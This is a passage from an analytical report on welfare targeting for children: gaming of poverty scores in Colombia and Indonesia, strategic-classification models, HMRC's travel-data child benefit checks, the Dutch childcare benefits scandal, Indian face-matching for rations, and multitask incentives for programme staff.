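A programme could test the conjecture by telling a random half of its parents that a child's weight will never affect the payments, and comparing how the children grow. If fear of losing the money was the cause, those parents' children should gain more weight than the others. The study's practical advice is to avoid giving the impression that poor growth brings rewards, which takes little effort whichever explanation is right.

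Feeding programmes stop the food when a child recovers, so they can't entirely avoid rewarding a low measurement. If a ration ends once the child's upper arm measures 125 millimetres around, a family that depends on the food has some reason to prefer 124. Very few parents would deliberately keep a child thin, but a programme can still weaken the incentive by giving the family some other support after the child leaves treatment.

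### Therapeutic food shared with the family

The incentive is stronger if the whole family eats the ration. *A mixed-methods nutrition, water, sanitation and hygiene knowledge, attitudes, and practices survey* (Lawry, Gabor and colleagues, 2025) covered 859 households in Jonglei state, South Sudan, in June and July 2023. About 27 percent of respondents with young children said one of their children had been treated for malnutrition. The researchers also interviewed 64 key informants, including community leaders, health workers and aid staff, and reported that families frequently share therapeutic food. One informant said that a diagnosis for one child "allows the entire family to benefit nutritionally".

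This evidence comes from interviews, and nobody measured how much food the sick children lost. Such a loss is plausible in a place where nearly three-quarters of women in the survey had skipped meals while breastfeeding their last child. Informants also said that the best food goes to the men.

Suppose a clinic prescribes three sachets a day and a mother divides them equally among the patient and two siblings. The patient gets one sachet and recovers slowly, if at all. Staff who assume the child ate all three may look for an illness that isn't there. The programme also helps this child less than a trial would suggest if the children in the trial ate their full ration. But the siblings may have needed the food too, so it would be wrong to count what they ate as waste. Telling a hungry family not to share probably won't work. A separate ration for the rest of the household might, though it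 costs more and makes the diagnosis even more valuable to the family.

### Altered scores in Colombia

Local officials usually have far more power over a score than any one family does. In 1994, Colombia began a survey called the Census of the Poor, which gave each family a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. The national government supplied the questionnaire and software, but municipalities scheduled and conducted the interviews and processed the answers.

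Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. In the early years, interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections. Many people believed that anyone interviewed would qualify, so local politicians could win support just by sending interviewers. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

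Some time after July 1997, the national government explained the formula to municipal officials. From 1998, far more families scored at or just below 47 than just above it, and this gap grew until 2003.

The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so in most places somebody must have changed the answers before the software calculated the scores. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were interviewed on a single day, and all of them scored 31. They had the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry worker. Nationally, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in a representative survey from 1993.

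Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and their scores don't bunch below 47. A recession in 1999 made many families poorer, but that would have moved scores on both sides of the cut-off. Separate household surveys from 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, show no break. The municipalities also did not shift their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods in a way that could explain the bunching.

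Local politics seems to have mattered. In the six months before an election, the break was larger in municipalities where mayoral races were closer and each vote mattered more. In two comparison periods further from an election, closeness made no difference. The break was also somewhat smaller in municipalities with more community organizations or newspaper readers to monitor officials, but these links were weak. Families and interviewers may also have altered answers, though they could hardly have produced 45,000 identical scores in a day.

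Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7 percent of the health and social security budget.

Lowering the scores may not have been harmful overall. Officials only lowered scores, so nobody became ineligible as a direct result. A family whose true score was 49 was hardly richer than one at 47, and its children may have needed insurance just as much. But the money spent on these families could have paid for more help to families below the cut-off. Votes are also a poor guide to need, since a poor child in a town with a safe mayor was less likely to get this favour than an equally poor child in a contested town.

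The altered scores also spoiled the comparison Campbell had recommended between people just above and just below a cut-off. If officials choose which families score just below 47, those families may differ from the ones just above it in ways that affect their children's health. An evaluator who ignored this could mistake differences that already existed for effects of the insurance.

### Televisions in Indonesia

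When Colombia began a second Census of the Poor in 2003, the government changed the questionnaire, kept the new formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Most governments guard against manipulation by not telling families how their answers count, although families can see which questions the interviewer asks.

Indonesia tested how families respond under these conditions in its 2015 targeting census of 25 million households. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government to vary two of the census questions at random across all 34 provinces. Depending on the province, the census asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and about either mobile phone SIM cards or modern toilets. The final formula used none of these answers, but families couldn't have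 known that.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked about the same items. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 15 percent less likely to report owning one. Television sales had not fallen, and the researchers estimate that at least 96 percent of the difference came from false reports. A year later the difference had disappeared. The researchers found no effect on reports of rooms, toilets or SIM cards, and none on the number of active SIM cards, although that estimate is less precise.

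This is good evidence that families did not give up televisions to look poor. If they had, doing the same with other items on the list could have been more harmful. A family that puts off building a toilet to protect its benefits risks its children's health, which is much worse than hiding a television.

The researchers measured the effect in the later survey, so they could not tell how many families lied in the census itself. The false survey answers are a separate problem. Families lied even though the government did not use the survey to choose recipients, and statisticians fit poverty formulas to surveys of this kind. If families who own televisions hide them, the next formula will give televisions the wrong weight, even if everyone answers honestly from then on.

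The two studies are compatible because Colombian officials had the formula and could change thousands of answers at once, while Indonesian families did not know it and could each change only their own answers. Neither study shows what Indonesian families would do if the government published the weights.

### When gaming is worth the trouble

Computer scientists call the study of this kind of behaviour *strategic classification*. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) summarizes the standard model, in which each person knows the decision rule and can change some of the features it uses, at a cost. A person makes a change if a favourable decision is worth more to them than the lowest cost of securing it.

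On the invented scorecard from the previous section, a family with three children, a concrete floor and a refrigerator scores 5. Suppose the cut-off is 0 and the benefit is worth 100. Hiding the refrigerator takes 30 points off the score, and the family puts the trouble and the risk of discovery at 10, so it hides the refrigerator and qualifies. A family with one child, a concrete floor and no refrigerator also scores 5, but it would have to dig up its floor to qualify. That would cost perhaps 300, so it leaves the floor alone and gets nothing. Both families were scored as equally poor, but only the one with something easy to hide gets the money.

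The second family could instead borrow a neighbour's child on the day of the interview, since an extra child takes 15 points off the score. Camacho and Conover mention stories of Colombian families borrowing and lending children this way.

Chen and colleagues doubt that people can calculate the best response to a complicated rule, even when an agency publishes the whole rule. They think people are more likely to compare a few options and pick the best. They also point out that a change can come from genuine effort rather than deception. For example, an applicant who studies for a language test gets a higher score and also learns the language. A children's programme can therefore reward things that help the child directly, such as vaccination, but it should be more careful about rewarding things that only tend to accompany wellbeing.

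### Weights that allow for gaming

Designers can rely less on features they know are easy to change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) provides a way to calculate how much less.

Take a score with one feature, *x*, and suppose that each unit of *x* raises a person's payment by the weight *β*. Changing *x* from its natural level *x*₀ costs

(*α*/2*γ*)(*x* − *x*₀)²

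where *α* measures how hard the feature is to change and *γ* measures how good this person is at changing it. Because the cost rises with the square of the change, small changes are cheap and large ones are expensive. The person goes on changing *x* until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when

*x* − *x*₀ = *γβ*/*α*

The person's score therefore rises by *β* times this amount, or *γβ*²/*α*. Halving the weight on a feature cuts the distortion to a quarter.

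If everyone had the same *γ*, every score would rise by the same amount and the ranking wouldn't change. People would waste some effort, but the agency would still choose the right people. The ranking goes wrong because *γ* differs from person to person. With *β* = 2 and *α* = 4, someone with *γ* = 1 gains 1 point, while someone with *γ* = 2.5 gains 2.5 points and can overtake a person who needs the money more.

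Ordinary regression finds the weights that best fit how people behave before they know the rule. Björkegren and colleagues instead choose the weights they expect to fit best after people have responded to it. These weights fit the original data less well, because some of the most informative features are also the easiest to change.

The researchers tested the method on 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the app paid people to change a single behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text they sent. From the responses, the researchers estimated how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. The person at the 90th percentile of ability to game the method found it 2.5 times as easy as the person at the 10th.

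In other weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to anyone it classified as a high earner, as intelligent or as an active phone user. The researchers randomly assigned people to the standard weights or the new ones, and also randomized whether people could see the weights. In the high-earner challenge, the standard weights cut the payment by 0.395 cents per outgoing text, and the new weights cut it by only 0.107 cents. The typical payment error, averaged over the three kinds of challenge, was as follows.

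| Rule | Weights hidden | Weights shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Showing people the standard weights increased the error by 23 percent. Replacing a secret standard rule with a published adjusted one would have increased it by only about 8 percent. This matters for children's programmes because families can't check or challenge a score if they don't know how the agency calculated it.

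The test was fairly small, with between 216 and 252 person-weeks of data for each published rule. The predictions were also poor to begin with, since phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income and the errors were larger than the average payment of about $3. So the experiment supports the adjustment, but not the use of phone records to find poor people. The word "proof" in the title was too strong, because publishing the adjusted rule still increased its error. A 2026 appendix to the paper has the more accurate title *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

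Few ministries could run an experiment like this before each survey. Asking people who know the setting is cheaper. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 177 people, from researchers to online workers in the United States, about how easily Kenyans would change each behaviour. Their answers correlated at 0.75 with the difficulty measured in the experiment, though they generally thought gaming was easier than it was. Experienced interviewers could probably say which answers on a poverty questionnaire families find easiest to fake.

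An agency that waits for gaming to appear and then refits its formula may take a very long time to reach a good one. In a simulation of an example chosen to show how badly this can go, people changed their behaviour after each new rule, and it took about a thousand rounds for the rule to become nearly as good as the adjusted one. That would take three thousand years in a country that surveys its households every three years. When each refit used only the latest data, the weights swung back and forth and never settled.

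### One cut-off for families who differ

Programmes can also account for gaming by changing the cut-off. In *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, Bong (2026) works out how far to move it for a programme that chooses whom to help based on how much they would benefit. Ideally, the programme would help everyone whose benefit *τ* is at least zero. In a children's programme with limited places, zero could mean that a child's gain equals the cost of the place.

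Suppose *τ* is a weighted sum of a person's features, the programme announces that it will help anyone whose score is at least *k*, and being helped is worth 1 to each person. Moving the features a distance *m* costs *λm*²/2, so a larger *λ* makes gaming harder. If *B* is the length of the vector of weights, the cheapest way to add *d* points is to move a distance of *d*/*B* in the direction in which the score rises fastest. This costs

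(*λ*/2)(*d*/*B*)²

The person does it if the cost is no more than 1, and so if *d* is no more than

*ρ* = *B*√(2/*λ*)

This *ρ* is the person's buffer, the largest number of points worth faking. If the announced cut-off is *k*, anyone whose true benefit is at least *k* − *ρ* can get in. When everyone has the same buffer, the programme can correct for this by announcing *k* = *ρ*. People then fake the difference, and those who get in are exactly those with a true benefit of at least zero.

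With a poverty score, families qualify by scoring low, so the government should lower the announced cut-off instead of raising it. If every family can take 5 points off its score, a cut-off of 47 lets in families whose true score is as high as 52. A government that wants to reach families with true scores up to 47 should therefore announce 42.

The remedy stops working when some people can fake more than others. The table uses Bong's example of two groups, with buffers of 0.90 and 0.35.

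| Announced cut-off | Acts as, for the group with buffer 0.90 | Acts as, for the group with buffer 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.35 |
| 0.35 | −0.55 | 0 |
| 0.625 | −0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.55 |

To keep out everybody whose benefit is below zero, the programme has to announce a cut-off of 0.90. People in the group less able to game then need a true benefit of at least 0.55 to get in. Those with a benefit between 0 and 0.55 are excluded because the other group is better at faking. No single cut-off is right for both groups, and the best one depends on how many people are near each line and on how the designer weighs admitting people wrongly against excluding them wrongly.

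Bong simulated three groups, with buffers of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35. Without correction, the programme lost 0.135 of benefit per person compared with the ideal, all of it from people who should not have been in the programme. A cut-off of about 0.90 reduced the loss to 0.014, but the worst-hit group lost 0.073. A cut-off of about 0.625 raised the overall loss slightly, to 0.020, but the worst-hit group lost only 0.027. Separate cut-offs for each group reduced the overall loss to 0.001, but the law may not allow them, and they only work if people can't pretend to belong to another group.

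In a children's programme, the families least able to game the measure may well be the poorest, who have little to hide and no friends in the mayor's office. But a street trader can understate her income more easily than a factory worker whose wages are on file, even if the trader is poorer. Before correcting for such differences, an agency would have to find out which families can fake which answers. It could also reduce the problem by dropping the questions that some families can fake much more easily than others.

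Bong's result relies on a simple cost formula, and an estimate of the buffer under one rule may not hold under another. Its most important assumption is that gaming leaves the benefit of treatment unchanged. That is reasonable when a family hides a refrigerator, because the children are as poor as before, but not when a family sells its milk cow to qualify, because it may end up needing the help.

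A stricter cut-off would also fail if some Brazilian families really did hold back their children's growth to qualify for food, because those children would still need the food. If a feeding programme responded by lowering its arm-circumference cut-off from 115 millimetres to 112, it would turn away honest families whose children measured 113, and the other families would have a reason to let their children get even thinner.

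## Checking eligibility without cutting off entitled children

Agencies also look for false claims among families they already pay, usually by comparing each claim with another set of records. This check lowers inclusion error but can raise exclusion error, because some entitled families have records that look wrong. When false claims are rare, the check can easily flag more entitled families than unentitled ones.

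### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 claims, of which 2 percent, or 200, are wrong. It runs a check that catches 90 percent of the wrong claims but also flags 5 percent of the correct ones. The check flags 180 wrong claims and 490 correct ones, so 73 percent of the 670 flagged families are entitled to the money.

A supplier could truthfully call this check 95 percent accurate, since it classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly. But an agency that flagged no claims would classify 98 percent correctly.

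If *q* is the share of claims that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong claims the check catches and *f* the share of correct claims it flags by mistake, the share of flagged claims that really are wrong is

*sq* / (*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

The table keeps *s* at 90 percent and changes the other two.

| Claims that are wrong | Correct claims flagged | Families flagged | Share of them entitled |
|---|---|---|---|
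| 0.5% | 5% | 543 | 92% |
| 2% | 5% | 670 | 73% |
| 2% | 1% | 278 | 35% |
| 10% | 5% | 1,350 | 33% |

Catching more of the wrong claims barely helps. Even if the check found all 200, 71 percent of the flagged families would be entitled. It helps much more to flag fewer correct claims, or to run the check only on groups where wrong claims are common.

A second check can also help. If it clears 80 percent of the entitled families and mistakenly clears 10 percent of the wrong claims, 98 entitled families and 162 wrong claims remain flagged. This works only if the second source has different errors from the first. Two registers that copied the same old address will match even though both are wrong.

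### Travel records as a proxy for emigration

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom, but a parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so a family that moves abroad can keep receiving the money for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find such families. HMRC estimated that fraud and error in child benefit totalled £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 percent of spending. It originally estimated that emigration accounted for £10 million to £30 million a year, a figure it called conservative.

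HMRC had no direct record of who had emigrated, so it used travel data as a proxy. The Home Office, the interior ministry, compared claimants with the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, and returned the names of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. These details show who intended to fly, so a parent who cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. A parent who flies out and takes a ferry home can appear never to have returned. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not prove where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

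HMRC tested the method between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Staff removed 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant's death, then looked up the rest in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn, where 527 appeared to have kept working in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries on the other 3,656, suspended their payments at once and asked them to prove they lived in the country. It found 61 percent of them ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other child benefit checks.

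The travel data did better than the invented check above, but the same arithmetic applies. If everyone HMRC did not find ineligible was entitled, the data wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of entitled claimants, but 46 percent of the flagged claimants that staff investigated were entitled. The payroll check kept payments going for some of them, but 1,411 entitled families still had theirs suspended.

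HMRC judged that the pilot had exceeded its objectives. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that the full scheme would return about £14 for every £1 spent. This was an excellent result by the usual standards for such work, which require at least £3. But the return includes only money saved, not the harm the check did to the 1,411 families.

### What changed before the rollout

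HMRC made three changes when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The most damaging was moving the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, and it considered the payroll records too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Operational, analytical and policy staff made the decision at a workshop in May. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed how the change would affect families.

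Staff at the same workshop lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, because they needed more information about rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The pilot's form had 14 questions and the new one had 73. HMRC believes most of the families received the long form but cannot say how many.

In the third change, which was unplanned, the Home Office searched the previous five years of travel instead of the last 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Those flagged included parents whose absence had ended before the child in the claim was born. HMRC says it missed the change because the share of claimants matched was about the same as before. That share can stay the same even when different people are matched, so reading a small sample of the matches would have been a better test.

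By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every case. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one of these families missed their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC asked families for return tickets, which those who never travelled would not have, as well as bank statements, a school letter and a summary from their doctor.

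| | 2024 pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, HMRC ran the payroll check only after complaints began, so the families it cleared had already lost payments, which never happened in the pilot. Including those families, about 14,000 entitled families had their payments suspended. The National Audit Office's press summary gives "over 8000", which leaves out the 5,327 families cleared by the payroll check.

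Running the payroll check first would have removed those families and raised the ineligible share of cases from 38 to about 49 percent. So the missing check explains much of the harm, but even with that check, HMRC would still have suspended payments to nearly 9,000 entitled families.

Northern Ireland had the worst results. Of 826 families HMRC investigated there, 744 were entitled. Many people in Northern Ireland fly out of a British airport and come home through Dublin, where the Home Office cannot see arrivals. In Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, a senior HMRC official suggests that the pilot may have been too small to reveal this problem. That is not very convincing, because if Northern Ireland had the same share of enquiries in the pilot as in the rollout, it had about 127, which should be enough to notice a 90 percent failure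 rate if anyone had looked at the region separately.

### What HMRC counted

HMRC tracked the number of compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented. It set no targets for how families experienced the process, and it could not tell the National Audit Office how long an entitled family waited on average to get its money back. Total complaints about child benefit did not rise, but the rollout covered only about 0.3 percent of families on the benefit, so their complaints would barely affect the total.

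Phone calls gave an earlier warning. The number of calls HMRC handled rose from 4 percent of its open enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13 percent two weeks later. HMRC opened nearly 13,900 more enquiries over the next three weeks. The warning was not entirely clear, since the figure had also reached 10 percent for a week in August, but calling back a few dozen families would have shown what was wrong.

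HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not answer its letters, so it counted some people as ineligible only because they had not replied. A family that has emigrated is likely not to reply, but so is one that has moved house or can't cope with a 14-page form. The Detail reports that about 14 percent of the pilot cases deemed ineligible were later overturned on appeal. From late October, HMRC also let families confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so some who had left may have kept their benefit. HMRC thinks this explains why the ineligible share fell from 54 to 38 percent. Only a thorough investigation of a sample of cases could show how many entitled families lost the benefit and how many ineligible families kept it.

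Earlier official counts were quite different from those in the table. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* gives more than 17,000 legitimate claims and 1,019 incorrect ones at the end of December 2025. In January, HMRC told members of parliament (MPs) that at least 71 percent of the suspensions were wrong, and in March it lowered this to about 60 percent. The table's figures come from the National Audit Office's own analysis and should replace the earlier ones, although they rely on unaudited HMRC data.

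Part of the confusion came from the order in which HMRC closed cases. In September, HMRC's chief executive sent the Treasury Committee revised monthly figures (Marks, 2026). At the end of December, only 8 percent of closed cases were ineligible, but 10,000 cases were still open. Entitled families had replied quickly, while HMRC waited before ending the claims of people who had not replied. By February the figure was 41 percent, and by July successful challenges had brought it down to 39 percent. Anyone who judges a check by its first few months of closed cases can misjudge it for the same reason.

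### Savings and a second attempt

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had expected for the year. That is about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims in the estimate, or nearly three years of payments for a family with two children. The estimate must therefore include payments that HMRC thinks it would otherwise have kept making for some time. Including them is fair if those families really had left and would not have told HMRC. But if a family was entitled and never replied, the estimate includes the child's loss as a saving.

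Marks accepts that HMRC made errors when it first used the data, and promises to carry out all the auditor's recommendations. He adds that entitled families received apologies and backdated payments. By April 2026, HMRC had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. HMRC cites the low sum as evidence that the effect on claimants was limited. The sum is weak evidence of how much harm occurred, because it depends on how many families knew they could claim and managed to prove a loss.

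The second rollout began in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. HMRC now checks payroll records first and includes ferry and rail journeys. It leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, cases where the child was born after the absence, and parents who had already opted out of payments because of the tax charge on higher earners. Families get a shorter form, need two kinds of evidence instead of four, and have a month to answer while payments continue. If they do not reply, HMRC suspends the benefit and gives them another month before it decides.

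By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and in just under half of the closed cases the claimant was ineligible. The final share could be higher, because cases where the claimant doesn't reply again take longer to close. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government first announced. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is considering looking for absences over a longer period, this time with safeguards such as excluding absences that ended before the claim began.

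The payroll check can't clear parents who are self-employed or living on benefits. According to The Detail, these parents make up most of the cases. The new design therefore protects employees from unnecessary enquiries better than it protects parents without a job, whose children probably need the money more.

### Small errors and full repayment in the Netherlands

The best-known failure of this kind is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The benefit covers part of what working parents pay for childcare, and the tax administration pays it in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 its benefits office used a statistical model to give applications a risk score, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was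 unlawful and discriminatory.

The model was only part of the problem, because investigators also treated parents as suspects based on the childcare agency they used. In 2014 the office stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same agency, before establishing that each family had done something wrong.

The office then read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove payment of the full personal contribution lost the whole year's benefit, even if the shortfall was small. Suppose childcare cost €15,000 for the year, of which the benefit covered €12,000 and the parent owed €3,000. If the parent could document only €2,700, the office would have reclaimed all €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have reclaimed a few hundred euros. The highest administrative court accepted the office's reading of the law until October 2019.

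This rule changes how much harm a wrong flag does. In the British case, an entitled family lost some weeks of payments and then got them back. A Dutch family with a missing receipt could owe tens of thousands of euros for several years of childcare. If officials decided that the error was deliberate or grossly negligent, the family could also lose access to an ordinary repayment plan. Parents lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke down under the debt. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

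Courts placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care. It is unclear how many of these placements the benefits office caused, because many of the families were already in difficulty. A later comparison by the national statistics office found that affected families had no higher rate of placements than similar families. But the comparison covered only removals from home, and children whose parents spent years in debt could suffer greatly without being removed.

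Compensation is still under way in 2026. Officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal. Recognised victims get at least €30,000, whatever their loss, and about 60 percent received exactly that, according to answers published by the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). The average payment was about €40,400 and the total was more than €1.7 billion, which implies that the government had recognised roughly 42,000 parents.

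Under the flat minimum, parents no longer have to document every euro, and the state pays some of them more than they lost. In July 2026, the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that press reports of possible overcompensation had led parliament to ask questions. Paying people without another long investigation means overpaying some of them, which seems reasonable after the harm the first investigations did.

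Parents who claim further damages do face a longer process, which is slow. The government wants to make each of them an offer by the end of 2027. One foundation that handles these claims was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to reach 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

Children of affected parents may now have claims of their own. In a case brought by the children of one such parent, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm they had suffered, in a judgment published on 25 November 2026. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions about the judgment to the government on 3 December in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If the judgment stands, the state's liability for a wrongful recovery can include harm to people who never filed a claim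 or signed a form.

### Matching faces for food rations in India

India checks eligibility when a family collects food. Its *anganwadi* centres, which provide nutrition and early care, hand out take-home food packets for children between six months and three years old. Since July 2025, workers have had to match a face before handing over these rations. A worker first verifies the family's identity against Aadhaar, the national identity database. At each collection, the worker photographs the parent or guardian with a phone, and an app called Poshan Tracker compares the photograph with a stored one.

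The government argues that face matching stops leakage, meaning food signed out for children who don't exist or who never receive it. Leakage is serious because every packet that a dishonest worker or supplier sells is one that a child does not eat. But a face match shows only that a registered adult came to the centre. It can't detect food that went missing before it got there, or show who ate the food at home.

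Workers have reported failed matches, weak phone signals, phones too old to run the app properly, and verification codes sent to numbers that families no longer use. A grandmother who comes because the mother is ill or working may also fail to match. Official progress figures count the people whose identity was verified but leave out the families who went home without food because the match failed.

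An invented example shows why the missing number matters. Suppose a district hands out 100,000 rations a month, of which 2,000 go to children who don't exist. Face matching stops all 2,000, but it also fails for 3 percent of the other 98,000, so 2,940 real children get nothing that month. If officials assume that the whole drop of 4,940 rations was leakage, they will report savings almost two and a half times the true figure, when most of those rations should have gone to real children.

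The harm also depends on whether the same families fail each month. If each family has an independent 3 percent chance of failing every month, about 31 percent of the children miss at least one ration in a year, but hardly any miss several. If the cause is an unregistered guardian or a village without a signal, the same 3 percent of children may miss all twelve rations. The second pattern is much more dangerous for a small child, even though the monthly failure rate is the same.

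### Who has to prove what

HMRC asked families for evidence before checking the payroll records already in its systems, although checking them would have required nothing from the families. When an agency doubts a claim, it should normally check all the records it holds before it writes to anyone.

Each extra document required also excludes some entitled families. If a family has a 95 percent chance of producing any given document in time, and the chances are independent, it has an 81 percent chance of producing four and a 90 percent chance of producing two. Under these assumptions, HMRC's reduction from four kinds of evidence to two could halve the failures. Families under stress probably do worse, because whatever prevents them from finding one document often prevents them from finding the others.

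HMRC defended its approach by comparing it with asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically. It expected its checks to affect less than 1 percent of recipients and place only a small burden on entitled families. It had a point about numbers, because if just 1 percent of 6.9 million families failed to reply, HMRC would stop paying 69,000 families, most of them probably entitled. But the burden on the families it picked out was not small, since they lost their income as well as having to fill in a form.

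### Suspend first or check first

The case for suspending payment at once is that a fraudulent claimant has a strong incentive to delay and money sent abroad is hard to recover. HMRC also cited the high share of ineligible cases in its pilot. The figures from the first rollout allow a rough test of this argument.

At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, or about £360 over eight weeks. If HMRC had kept paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for eight weeks while it checked, and had recovered none of the money, it would have lost about £3.3 million. That is under 6 percent of the £60 million it expects to have saved. HMRC saved no benefit money by suspending the entitled families, because it had to pay them back.

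Let *p* be the share of flagged families who are ineligible, *b* the money paid during the check, *u* the share of it that the agency could never recover and *h* the harm to an entitled family from the interruption, expressed in money. Suspending first is worthwhile only if

*pub* > (1 − *p*)*h*

With *p* at 39 percent and *b* at £360, *h* must be below about £230 if the agency can recover none of the money, and below about £115 if it can recover half. An interruption with full back payment may well do less harm than that to a comfortable family, but the MP Andrew Snowden warned that for a poor one it can mean "missed rent, debt, or reliance on food banks", as quoted in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*.

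Much stronger evidence can justify suspending payments. If 95 percent of flagged claims are ineligible, suspension is worthwhile as long as the harm to each entitled family is below £6,840. An agency might reasonably stop payments at once when a reliable register shows that the claimant has died, provided someone contacts whoever now looks after the child. It has less reason to stop them immediately because of an airline booking.

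HMRC's new process removes much of the need to choose between stopping wrong payments and protecting entitled families. HMRC sends the family a letter, keeps paying for a month, and suspends payment only if nobody replies. Someone who has emigrated gets a few extra weeks of benefit but still has to answer. An entitled family that never opens the letter still loses its payments, so a phone call or text before the suspension is worth the small cost.

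A family that receives £360 in cash late can still pay off part of a debt, but a ration in June cannot replace the food a one-year-old missed in April. So if a face match fails, the worker should hand over the ration, record the failure and resolve the identity problem before the next collection. A dishonest worker could abuse this exception, so supervisors would need to visit some of the families recorded under it. In the invented district, handing over those 2,940 rations would lose little of the saving, as long as the visits kept workers from using the exception to record imaginary children.

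### Counting wrongful refusals

An agency can't tell from the number of claims it stops whether it has cut off entitled children. Appeals help, but they reveal only the mistakes that families had the time and confidence to contest. A better method is to draw a random sample of the families who lost their benefit and investigate each case, with visits or several calls if necessary.

Suppose an agency has ended 9,300 claims, investigates a random sample of 300 and finds that 30 of those families were entitled to the benefit. It would estimate that 10 percent of all the families, or 930, lost the benefit wrongly, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 610 to 1,250. It can restore the benefit to the 30 families at once and use their cases to learn what went wrong for the others. The sample has to include people who never replied, even though they are the hardest to find, because they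 are the ones the agency is most likely to have cut off by mistake.

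## Judging the agencies and staff

Ministries and funders need proxies to judge the people who run a programme, just as those people need proxies to judge families. The choice of proxy affects which parts of the work get done. An agency judged only on the false claims it stops has little reason to investigate a sample of the families it has cut off, which would reveal its own mistakes. HMRC mostly counted the false claims it stopped and the money it saved.

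### Paying for one task out of two

The standard economic model of this problem comes from Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom's 1991 article *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them much better than others, and the worker decides how to divide her effort.

Suppose a childcare worker has eight hours a day to divide between feeding children and playing with them. The programme weighs the children, but nobody measures the play. Let *x* hours on either activity give the children √*x* of benefit, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. If the worker cares equally about both, she spends four hours on each, and the total benefit is 2 + 2 = 4.

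The programme then starts to pay her for weight gain, which makes the benefit from feeding count twice as much to her as the benefit from play. She now chooses *x* to maximize

2√*x* + √(8 − *x*)

and spends 6.4 hours on feeding and 1.6 on play. The benefit from feeding rises from 2 to about 2.53, so an evaluation that looked only at weight would report a 26 percent improvement. But the benefit from play falls from 2 to about 1.26, and the total falls to about 3.8. The children are slightly worse off.

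The payment might also make her work longer. If she still divided her time in the same proportions, the children would be better off than before once she worked about 8.9 hours a day. The scheme could therefore help children whose workers had been doing very little and harm those whose workers were already working hard.

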